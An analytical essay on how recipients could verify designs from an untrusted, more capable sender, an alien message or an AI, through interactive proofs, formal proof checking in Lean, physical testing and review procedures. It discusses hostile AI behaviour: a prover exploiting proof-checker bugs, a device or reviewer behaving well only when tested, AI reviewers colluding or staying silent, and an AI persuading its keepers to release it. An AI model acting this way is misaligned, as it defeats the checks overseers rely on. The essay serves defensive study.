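Some true claims have no known proof short enough for anyone to read. For example, two graphs (networks of points joined by lines) are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A sender can prove that they are isomorphic by supplying the relabelling. Proving that no relabelling works is much harder, because two graphs with 100 points each have about 10¹⁵⁸ relabellings to rule out.

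Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity*, showed that a prover can still demonstrate this by answering questions. The verifier, who has an ordinary computer, repeats three steps:

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Relabel its points at random and send the result to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which graph it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was relabelled. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so no amount of intelligence can recover the coin toss from it. A cheating prover therefore has a 1/2 chance of passing each round and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 rounds.

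This refutes the idea that a smarter party can always convince a less intelligent one of a falsehood. The result holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and tries to cheat. But the verifier must keep the coin toss secret, because an AI that could read the verifier's memory would win every round.

The method, known as an interactive proof, works for far more than graphs. The cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that it covers every yes-or-no question a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take billions of years. One such question is whether a given player wins from a given position in the board game Hex if both sides play perfectly, so a poor player could in principle verify a perfect player's answer. The guarantee holds only while the verifier follows the procedure. A prover that failed a round could still argue that the test was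 unfair, and a verifier who listened would again be judging a persuasive case.

The sender of a static message cannot answer questions. Twenty rounds of questions and answers with someone at Kepler-22 would take 24,000 years, or 1,200 if the verifier sent all 20 graphs at once. An alien message can therefore include only proofs that need no questioning, such as a pair of factors, a relabelling or a formal proof.

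Readers of a fixed text can still use randomness. If an ordinary argument has one false step in 1,024, a few spot checks will probably miss it. But in the early 1990s, computer scientists found a way to rewrite formal proofs so that any attempt to prove a false claim contains inconsistencies in a large share of the places a reader might check. Readers pick a few places at random, and the number of symbols they need to read stays the same however long the proof is. Each check catches a false claim at least half the time, so 20 checks again leave less than one chance in a million of accepting one. The author must finalize the text before the readers choose where to look, and a radio message meets that condition automatically.

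### Designs that carry their own proof

In 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same principle to designs in a method they called proof-carrying code, which Necula developed further in a 1997 paper. Their example was a packet filter, a short program that decides which incoming network messages reach an application. A packet filter runs fastest in the core of the operating system, but a malicious program there could overwrite anything.

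The owner of the computer sets a safety policy, for example that the filter may read the message but write only to its own small area of memory. The programmer supplies the filter with a formal proof that it obeys this policy. Before running it, the computer works out from the filter's code what statement must be true for the filter to obey the policy, then checks that the proof establishes that statement. If somebody has altered the filter, the computer will work out a different statement and the old proof will normally fail. If the old proof still succeeds, the altered filter also obeys the policy.

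A filter with a buffer overrun, the attack Marcus Leech analysed, would break this policy, so nobody could write a valid proof for it. The owner also doesn't have to read any explanation of how the filter works. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, notes that once the statement is right, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. People who receive a design with such a proof could skip the design's persuasive passages.

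The guarantee covers only what the policy specifies. A filter that used memory correctly could still discard every message from a hospital. An alien AI could fully obey the same policy and still persuade its keepers to release it.

The amount of work required used to be another obstacle. Langley cites the engineers who proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct. The proofs took them about ten times as long as designing and writing the program. Hales gives a similar example from mathematics, where the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. AI has changed this very quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days.

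### What happened when an AI posted 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have already had to deal with many arguments from a very capable AI model. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so the model could write far faster than anyone could read.

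OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a long paper, but a proof checker would have rejected any step that depended on it.

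About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker called Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog. The three withdrawn manuscripts did not. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement at the top of the code is true, whatever the author's motives. A reader must still check that this statement matches the claim in the prose.

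Xena illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A programmer might write that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover the mistake.

A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Suppose a theorem states that the energy source is safe whenever its core is colder than absolute zero. Nothing can be that cold, so the theorem holds for every device, including a bomb. Any reader would notice this condition, but an author could spread an equivalent one over hundreds of definitions.

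Among 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the whole result, but someone who saw the paper next to a file that Lean had accepted could easily assume it did.

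Four days after the release, Gavin Leech, Lucca Fraser and Peli Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena noted that people had still not checked this systematically, though the post gives no reason to expect failures.

This job varies enormously in difficulty. One of OpenAI's most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library, so there is little room for trickery. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the Xena post reports that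 its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

Xena considers Axiom's proof of the statement by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This inference is sensible if the author is honest, since an accidental error would probably have made the theorem false. The proof would be much weaker evidence coming from a hostile author, who could deliberately choose wrong definitions to make it work.

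Recipients can avoid this by writing the formal statement themselves. They could then ask an AI to prove it, and the AI would not control what the terms meant. They could not ask an alien for a proof, but an AI on Earth could try to prove their statement using ideas from the alien's derivation. Even an unreliable AI could help, since the checker would reject its mistakes.

People can verify a proof without understanding it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem whose proof still worried him. The team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. The physicists could likewise become certain of the derivation and still have little idea how the energy source would behave in a situation no theorem covered.

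### Whether to trust the checker

A superior intelligence might find it easier to fool a proof checker than a physicist. Lean relies on a small program, its kernel, to approve every proof, and people found several bugs in it during 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) attributes this to AI models becoming very good at finding such bugs. Some people feared that an AI might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless somebody asked it to, but a hostile author would have a strong motive to try.

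One defence is to use several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they do not share a bug. By December 2026, a public collection contained 36 checkers for Lean proofs. Breitner created a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement, and people used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody has to check the checker's proof too, so people still have to trust some logic and code. But they can study these long before any message arrives, and the sender has no part in writing them.

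Checking can also bring back the danger of running a stranger's code. When Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the files in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete everything on the machine. He then ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a computer with 96 processor cores. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) notes that users can export proofs for independent checking. A separate checker can then read the exported proof as data instead of running it as a program.

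### From the proof to the device

A formal proof about the energy source would concern a mathematical model of it. If the model omits something, the device can be dangerous even if the proof is correct.

American physicists made an error of this kind in 1954, when they exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb released 15 and spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands. They had treated one of the two types of lithium in the fuel as practically inert, but it reacted under intense neutron bombardment and made the explosion much larger. If a formal proof that the bomb could not exceed 8 megatons had made the same assumption about lithium, its logic might have been flawless and its conclusion still false.

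The recipients would also have to define "safe" before anyone could prove that the design was safe. They might require that the radiation outside the casing stay below a legal limit for thirty years. But any definition covers only the harms people thought of when they wrote it. The refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer would have met a definition based on fire and poisoning.

Physical tests include effects that the model leaves out, but they have limits even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Before the Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service, engineers put part of its cabin through more than 15,000 simulated flights. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,300 and 900 real flights. The engineers had previously subjected the test cabin to much higher pressure, which strengthened the metal where cracks would otherwise have started and made it stronger than the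 cabins passengers flew in.

A more basic problem is that a test can't detect leaks that begin after it ends. Suppose engineers run 1,000 energy sources for four years and none of them leaks. If the chance of a leak were the same every year, they could be 95% confident that it was below about 1 in 1,300 per device per year. But a design that always starts to leak after five years would also pass this test.

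Engineers often use heat to speed up ageing. By a common rule of thumb, chemical changes go twice as fast for every extra 10°C, so an extra 50°C would compress five years into about 57 days. This might expose a seal that slowly becomes brittle, but it would not expose a leak that depended on radioactive decay, which heat does not speed up. To choose the right ageing test, engineers need to know roughly what will go wrong.

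A hostile designer could also make the device behave well during tests. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Recipients of the energy source could test it under conditions its designer would not expect, and replace any control software with their own.

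### Tests for dangers nobody has listed

If the device depends on new physics, the recipients may not know which tests to run. For example, a radiation detector responds only to particles that interact with it, so an unknown particle might pass through undetected.

Some measurements can reveal a danger without identifying it. In the early twentieth century, physicists noticed that energy seemed to disappear in a type of radioactive decay. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle was carrying it away, and physicists detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Engineers could likewise compare the energy the reaction should release with all the heat and electricity that come out. A shortfall would indicate that something else was escaping.

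However, a harmful leak could be too small to notice this way. If the device produces 50 megawatts and the engineers can account for 99.9% of it, 50 kilowatts remain unexplained. A dose of ordinary radiation that would kill many of the people exposed to it transfers only about 300 joules to an adult's body, and 50 kilowatts supplies that much energy in less than a hundredth of a second.

Engineers could also keep plants and mice next to a running unit. If the mice got sick, that would be a warning even if nobody could explain why. Healthy mice would be reassuring about harms that appear within a couple of years, but less so about harms that take decades or affect only humans.

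### Sorting the claims about the energy source

The rationale for the energy source contains very different kinds of claims, and a reader who finds it convincing as a whole may not notice when it shifts from one kind to another. The table separates them and adds a few that such a rationale would probably need to include.

| Basis | Claim | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
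| Proof | The derivation follows from accepted equations | Formal proof of a statement the physicists write | Whether the equations hold in these conditions |
| Proof | In the model, the reaction stops if the cooling fails | Formal proof | Whether the model omits anything |
| Small-scale test | The device produces no smoke | Measure what comes out of one unit | Very little |
| Small-scale test | One component is just a heat shield | Replace it with an ordinary heat shield | Whether it has another effect in untested conditions |
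| Small-scale test | The reaction starts only above a certain size | Build up to that size gradually | What happens at larger sizes |
| Long test | No radiation escapes for thirty years | Run several units in a remote place | Later leaks and undetectable radiation |
| Sender's word | Ten thousand units are as safe as one | None before people build thousands | Any effect that depends on the total number |
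| Sender's word | The rationale mentions every serious danger | None that is complete | Dangers nobody has thought to test for |
| Sender's word | The sender wishes humanity well | None | Almost everything |

Engineers could test the heat shield by replacing it with an ordinary one. If the device works just as well, they can leave out the sender's version and whatever else it might do. If the device stops working, the sender's explanation of the shield was wrong or incomplete.

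The claim about size is more troublesome. If a tabletop version does nothing, that is consistent with both the sender's explanation and a fraud. Even if the sender is honest, people would have to run their first real test at a size that could be dangerous.

Enrico Fermi's team got round this problem when they built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942. They assembled it in layers and counted the neutrons as it grew. The counts rose in a regular way that let them predict the size at which a chain reaction would sustain itself, so they could approach that point slowly and stop. The physicists checking the design could look in the derivation for a similar signal that should appear below the threshold. They can continue in small steps if it predicts one and the measurements agree, but they have no early warning if it predicts none.

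The claims at the bottom of the table are the hardest to check but matter most to the decision. Recipients can rely less on the sender's word by running more varied tests for longer, but they can't avoid relying on it entirely while the physics is still new to them.

### Working out the design again

Physicists could treat the message as a hint that such a reaction exists, try to derive the reaction from science they already understand, and then design their own device instead of building the sender's. If the sender had chosen its design because the device would also work as a radio beacon, the physicists' version would probably not include the beacon.

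They could also limit how many people the rationale could persuade. Software companies sometimes copy a rival's product with a "clean room" procedure, in which one team studies the original and describes what it does, and another team that has never seen it builds a new version from the description. For the energy source, a small group could read the message and give the engineers only equations that a proof checker had accepted and predictions that experiments had confirmed. The engineers would never see the passages about ending poverty and war. But if the message had persuaded members of the small group, they could still steer the engineers by choosing what to pass on.

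The work might take decades, and human scientists might never manage it if the sender's concepts were far beyond them. It would also remove only the dangers specific to the sender's design. If the reaction itself produces the harmful radiation, the human version will produce it too. Its builders might trust it more than the alien one, because they would feel they understood it.

### Using other AI systems as reviewers

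The recipients could ask several AI systems to look for flaws. These systems can read hundreds of pages quickly and, unlike officials, face no pressure from voters who want cheap electricity. But they may share blind spots, as might the language models used for decoding.

Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of missing the leak. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. Now suppose that 8% of the time, the leak is a kind of problem absent from all their training data, and all three miss it. The chance that they all miss it is then at least 8%, and adding a hundred more reviewers with the same gap would not reduce it below that.

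The theory of interactive proofs gives some reason to think that using more than one AI could help. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or and colleagues introduced a version with two provers who cannot communicate during the questioning, like suspects in separate rooms. By comparing their answers, the verifier can check a larger class of mathematical claims than with one prover. The provers cannot reliably cheat, even if they agree on a strategy beforehand. But this guarantee applies only to precisely stated questions with a suitable protocol. If someone simply asks two AI systems whether the energy source is safe, both could easily give the same wrong answer because they agreed on a strategy beforehand or learned the same mistake in training.

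A safer approach is to ask reviewers for things that people can check. A reviewer might identify an invalid step in the derivation, suggest an experiment that a leaking device would fail, or supply a formal proof. A bad suggestion would waste some time, but a good one would be useful even if it came from an AI nobody trusted. A reviewer that reports no problems provides nothing to check. It may report none because the design is sound, because it can't detect the flaw, or because it wants people to build the device.

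When a reviewer reports no flaws in a design, recipients can estimate how reliable that result is by hiding known flaws in other designs and counting how many the reviewer finds. They can plant only flaws that they understand, so a reviewer that finds all of them may still miss one that depends on new physics. A reviewer might also recognise the test and behave better than it would with a real design.

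AI reviewers built on Earth are unlikely to share an alien's aims, but they may know little of its physics. When the author is an AI, a reviewer from the same company would be better able to follow its reasoning, but also more likely to have the same blind spots or the same reasons to keep quiet.

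## What rules apply to recipients, and would they help?

Testing a design protects people only if they wait for the results before building it. Ordinary laws on reactors and medicines would apply to an alien design as they do to a human one. The main rules written for messages from space are in the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (1 June 2026).

Under the Declaration, researchers who think they have detected a signal should first try to confirm it, ideally with observations by several facilities and more than one organisation. They don't have to disclose this work until they have confirmed the discovery. They should then promptly inform the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Their report should include the underlying data and "any detected information content", and they should store the data in at least two places where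 other scientists can use it. Nobody should reply to the signal before international consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies.

If astronomers received the message about the energy source and followed these principles, they would publish the rationale along with the drawings. None of the principles covers what readers do next, so readers could build the device, run an enclosed program or obey a warning without breaking any of them. The rule against replying covers only transmissions to the senders. If the message contained an AI, people could run it and talk to it for years without breaking that rule.

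The Declaration is also voluntary. The Academy is a non-governmental organisation, and the drafters decided against asking institutions to sign the new version (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025, *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*). They regard it as best practice for which the whole SETI community is responsible. According to Garrett, in *First contact with extraterrestrials*, the committee hopes the United Nations will review and note it, but that would not make it binding. The Academy also plans a permanent sub-committee, with experts in law, ethics and social science, to advise after a detection (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026, press release). The sub-committee could recommend that nobody build the energy source yet, but it could not stop anyone.

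### Turchin's stricter rules

Turchin thinks the existing rules give little protection and proposes several more. Nobody should follow any instructions in a message, run any program it contains or build any mechanism it describes. The discoverers should reveal the signal's exact origin only to a small group of trustees. They should not publish the message's full content, give it to other institutions or keep it on a computer connected to the internet. If the message proves dangerous, governments should jam the signal with a satellite and forbid people to record it again.

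The table shows how much each rule would help if everybody obeyed it.

| Rule | Harmful program | Harmful device | False warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run no program | Prevents the harm | No effect | No effect |
| Build no mechanism | No effect | Prevents the harm | No effect |
| Follow no instructions | Prevents the harm | Prevents the harm | Depends on the wording |
| Restrict source and content | Fewer people can run it | Fewer people can build it | Fewer people can disprove it |

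The ban on running programs applies only to code. The ban on building deals with the most common way a rationale could do harm, since nobody would build the energy source, however convincing the case for it was. But people who gave up an experiment because they believed a false warning would obey the ban and still do what the sender wants. The ban would also not stop a government from closing its power stations because it expected cheap energy soon.

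The sender of the false warning could avoid a ban on following instructions by replacing the instruction "Do not experiment with this particle" with the claim "Experiments with this particle have destroyed eleven planets." Physicists who read that would cancel the experiment on their own judgement. To prevent this, they would have to disregard everything the message claimed, including true warnings. A safer compromise might be to heed a warning for a fixed period, such as ten years, while physicists look for natural events that would already have caused the disaster if the warning were true. They would then have to justify any extension with their own findings.

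The restrictions on access may be impossible to enforce. Turchin notes that a private dish one to three metres across could receive a strong enough signal once its owner knew where to point it. Hippke and Learned think containment might be possible if only one observatory received the message, and only once. If the signal repeats, anyone with suitable equipment can record it.

Turchin's most drastic proposal is to postpone SETI until humanity has its own superintelligent AI to screen messages, or to concentrate all the research in one centre. The physicist Alexander Panov told Turchin that postponement would not work and that a united international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin also concedes that a human-built AI might be defeated by an alien one with millions of years of development.

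### Secrecy or openness

In a 2020 paper, Ken Wisian, a retired American general, and John Traphagan argued that the main danger of detecting a signal might come from other humans. A state that expected to find valuable science in a message might try to keep it for itself, and its rivals might fight to prevent this, even if a monopoly was never possible. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) reports that Wisian and Traphagan recommended protecting radio telescopes much as governments protect nuclear plants and biological weapons laboratories.

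In *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*, Wisian (2020) summarises the argument that if only about a dozen facilities in the world can communicate with distant aliens, a superpower could keep its own and disable the rest, since there would be fewer targets than the American-led coalition attacked in Iraq. To prevent this, Wisian asks for binding treaties and for international facilities that share their data with every partner country and have staff from several countries in the chain of command.

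Wright and colleagues reply that the monopoly is unrealistic. Large radio telescopes are expensive because they can do many jobs. Once astronomers know a signal's position and frequency, a much simpler receiver, costing between tens of thousands and a few million dollars, will usually be enough. Many satellite dishes could receive the signal. If the superpower wanted a conversation, each exchange would take at least eight years, because the nearest star is four light years away, and its rivals would have time to build their own equipment.

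Wright and colleagues also think tight security could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent, because foreign governments might take a newly fortified telescope as a sign that its owners had found something. Security might also fail, since the secrets of nuclear weapons leaked within a few years despite intense efforts to protect them. They would prefer that observatories publish raw data as soon as they can and that countries send scientists to work on one another's projects. They would still protect individual researchers from harassment.

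Wright and colleagues also argue that a message is unlikely to give anyone a sudden technological advantage. Medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons, because they lacked both the background and the industry. This is less reassuring if the sender wants people to build something, because the sender can choose a design within their abilities and explain the background in the rationale. Wright and colleagues accept that there may be exceptions in fields where humans are already close to a breakthrough, such as fusion power and advanced AI. The energy source could well be one of these exceptions.

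Garrett (October 2026) agrees that nobody could monopolise a signal, but expects that states and companies would still race to decode and apply a message if people believed it contained useful knowledge. Some large companies already have the necessary computing power, AI systems and networks of ground stations, and they have no duty to disclose what they find. Such a race would reward speed over care, so a company that had decoded the assembly instructions but not the safety section would be under pressure to start building.

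Garrett acknowledges that nobody can recall a widely copied message, and that people may have to decide whether to release it before they understand its hazards. He still concludes that "the risks of secrecy exceed the risks of disclosure". Open data lets other scientists catch faulty instruments, interference and self-serving interpretations. Secrecy would also often come too late, because astronomers must share a signal's details to confirm it and may not discover until later that it contains a message.

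These are good reasons to be open about what a signal contains, but they don't show that openness is safe when the content is an accurate recipe for something a single laboratory could make. Each additional reader is another person who might act on it, and neither Garrett nor Wright and colleagues estimate how large that risk is. Openness suits the energy source better, because thousands of critics could examine the case for it but few groups could afford to build it. It also suits the false warning, which would stop being persuasive as soon as one laboratory disproved it. For a dangerous molecule, even a few months of secrecy might be useful if a small group could discover the danger in that time.

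Garrett also asks, but does not answer, what standards of evidence and reproducibility should apply to AI-assisted decodings. An AI's reading of a message may be persuasive even though nobody can fully trace how the system reached it or show that it is faithful to the signal. It would be reasonable to require that a second team can reproduce the result from the raw signal using published steps, and that the decoder can predict parts of the message it has not seen, which it could not do if it had invented the structure. Neither test would prove that the decoder had understood the meaning, so readers could also insist that every sentence about safety correspond to particular symbols in the signal. If a maintenance schedule corresponded to none, they would know that the decoder had made it up.

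### The cost of refusing

People could avoid all these dangers by destroying the message unread, but they would also lose anything good in it. Despite their paper's title, Hippke and Learned encourage people to read a message, and say that only a risk-averse recipient should destroy a complex one. Reading the message doesn't commit anyone to building the energy source, so the harder decision is how long to wait after reading it.

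Waiting can lead to many deaths. Suppose the energy source has a 95% chance of being safe and would save 100,000 lives a year by replacing dirtier fuels. Delaying it for a ten-year test would lead to an expected 950,000 deaths. If the test would catch half of all dangerous designs, it has a 2.5% chance of preventing a disaster, so it saves lives overall only if the disaster would kill more than 38 million people. One leaking unit in a remote place would be very unlikely to do that, but tens of thousands of units near cities might. These figures support building a few units fairly soon and waiting much longer before building thousands.

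A reader commenting on *Could a single alien message destroy us* objects that expert review would mostly delay useful technology, because hardly any messages would be both clever enough to kill everyone and clumsy enough for a human panel to detect. This is a strong objection to a panel that only reads the message. It is weaker against a panel that orders tests, because persuasion can't change the results, though the sender may have designed the device to pass.

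In Turchin's case of a doomed civilisation, running an alien AI raises the chance of survival from 1% to 50%, so refusing to run it would be the greater risk. The arithmetic is right, and it would apply equally to a machine or a policy.

It also shows why a hostile sender would want people to think they were doomed. The next table assumes that the alien AI has a 50% chance of saving its recipients and otherwise destroys them. In the last column, the recipients first run a perfect, instant test and accept the AI only if it passes.

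| Chance of surviving if they refuse | If they accept without a test | If they test first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% |

People with a 50% chance of surviving on their own gain 25 percentage points from the test. People who believe their chance is 1% gain only half a point, because they expect to die anyway if the AI fails. Even a 1% risk of dying during the test would cancel that gain. A sender could therefore make caution look pointless without presenting any evidence that its design is safe.

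Humans cannot calculate the 1% figure from experience, because they know of only one technological civilisation and it has not died out. The message might supply the figure, perhaps with a long list of dead civilisations. But a hostile sender would have at least as much reason as an honest one to include such a list, so the list would be little or no evidence that humanity was doomed. A specific claim would be more useful. If the senders wrote that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2060, astronomers could look for it.

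Turchin offers one argument for a high extinction rate that does not rely on the sender's word. Hostile messages are an effective strategy only if most young civilisations die out before they start to expand, so finding such a message would be evidence that they do. But readers could use this argument only after concluding that the message was hostile, and then they should no longer give it a 50% chance of saving them. Turchin also imagines people who see signs of an approaching catastrophe themselves. That would be a much better reason to gamble, if they had noticed the signs before the message pointed them out.

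The 50% figure is no better founded. It might reflect complete ignorance about whether the AI would save or destroy its recipients, but someone who added a third possibility, such as an AI that kept people alive as servants, could equally well give each outcome a one-in-three chance. Turchin thinks that self-replicating messages, which take over their recipients, are probably the most common kind. That would suggest odds worse than even, but his view depends partly on a guess about how much civilisations spend on transmitting. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning, whom Wright and colleagues quote, argues that policy should start from an admission that nobody knows the risks of contact "rather than efforts to calculate the unimaginable".

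Recipients might still have to choose, but they could at least write down their own estimate of humanity's chances before reading the message, then change it only in response to evidence they had checked themselves.

### What recipients could do

They could also decide in advance which tests a design must pass, how long the tests must last and who has to approve the result. A promise to refuse is not enough, since some AI-box gatekeepers were sure they would refuse and still gave in. There is better evidence for fixing the standard of proof. Since 2000, researchers running large American clinical trials have generally had to register beforehand the outcome by which they will judge a treatment. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart and circulatory disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the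 25 published later. Other changes may have contributed, but one would expect such a drop if researchers could no longer choose a favorable outcome after seeing the data.

Some people doubt that anyone can write good rules before a message arrives. Wright and colleagues quote a 1990 warning by Kopal that lawmakers should wait until they are dealing with established facts. According to Blue Marble Space and Lau (2026), in *What Happens After First Contact?*, Denning argues that earlier speculation shapes how people interpret a real discovery. Both objections are stronger against detailed rules about what a message might contain than against a rule such as "No full-sized unit before two independent teams have tested a small one", which could apply to almost any machine. For a design with a minimum working size, like the energy source, the teams would need a different first step, and they should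 agree on it before they read the sender's argument for skipping the small version.

Recipients could divide their readers into groups that reach conclusions separately before comparing them. The debate experiments by Carro and colleagues support collecting written votes before the groups meet, but groups that read the same misleading rationale may make the same mistake. The groups could instead read different parts, with one studying the derivation and another only the drawings. That would limit how much of the sender's case any one person read, but everyone might miss a danger that was apparent only from both parts together. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

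Some evidence supports delay. In the persuasion experiments, most of the AI's effect on people's opinions had disappeared within months. A government could therefore require a second vote six months after the first. Delay would help much less if members spent the interval rereading the rationale, so they might have to give up their copies and vote on the basis of test results. Delay also preserves the chance to change course. *X-risks of SETI and METI?* tentatively makes this argument for holding off SETI itself, because people who learn that aliens exist cannot unlearn it. The argument is stronger for building a device, since people who postpone it can still build it later. But a government that expects its rivals to build first may not feel able to wait, and the race Garrett predicts would make waiting harder.

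The most promising measure may be a review by people who have never seen the rationale. Danry and colleagues found that a deceptive verdict misled people more when it came with an explanation, so these reviewers should be harder to mislead. They would lose some help when the design was good, but the loss may be small, because explanations have added little to the accuracy of decisions on average.

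These reviewers would still need something to judge. Si and colleagues found that experts noticed serious problems in finished projects that they had missed in the written proposals. For the energy source, the reviewers could receive the drawings, the measurements from each test unit and a list of everything the engineers could not explain. They would not be told what the device was supposed to do for humanity, or which parts the sender considered harmless. Someone who had read the rationale would have to prepare the file, and the rationale could influence what they left out. A second person who had not read the rationale should therefore be able to request any measurement. No experiment has compared engineers who have a rationale with engineers who do not, so the evidence for this kind of review comes from much simpler tasks.

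All four measures would also work for a design from an AI, and some would work better. The AI's developers can rehearse the procedure on designs with known flaws and count how many pass. They can also ask for the design without a rationale, or prevent the AI from sending new arguments during a delay. If reviewers need to question the AI, they can agree on the questions beforehand and have someone outside the review remove anything that only promotes the design from the answers. Recipients of an alien message could not rehearse with its author, although they could practise on designs by humans or AI systems.

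Turchin's ban on building is much less suitable for an AI, because people usually ask one for a design in order to use it, and they could not put every suggestion through years of blind review. A company that wants a lighter bicycle frame can build one and test it until it breaks. The full procedure would make sense for designs that could hurt many people before anyone noticed a fault, such as a new microbe or the energy source. Developers would have to decide which designs belonged in that group before the AI could argue that its own did not.
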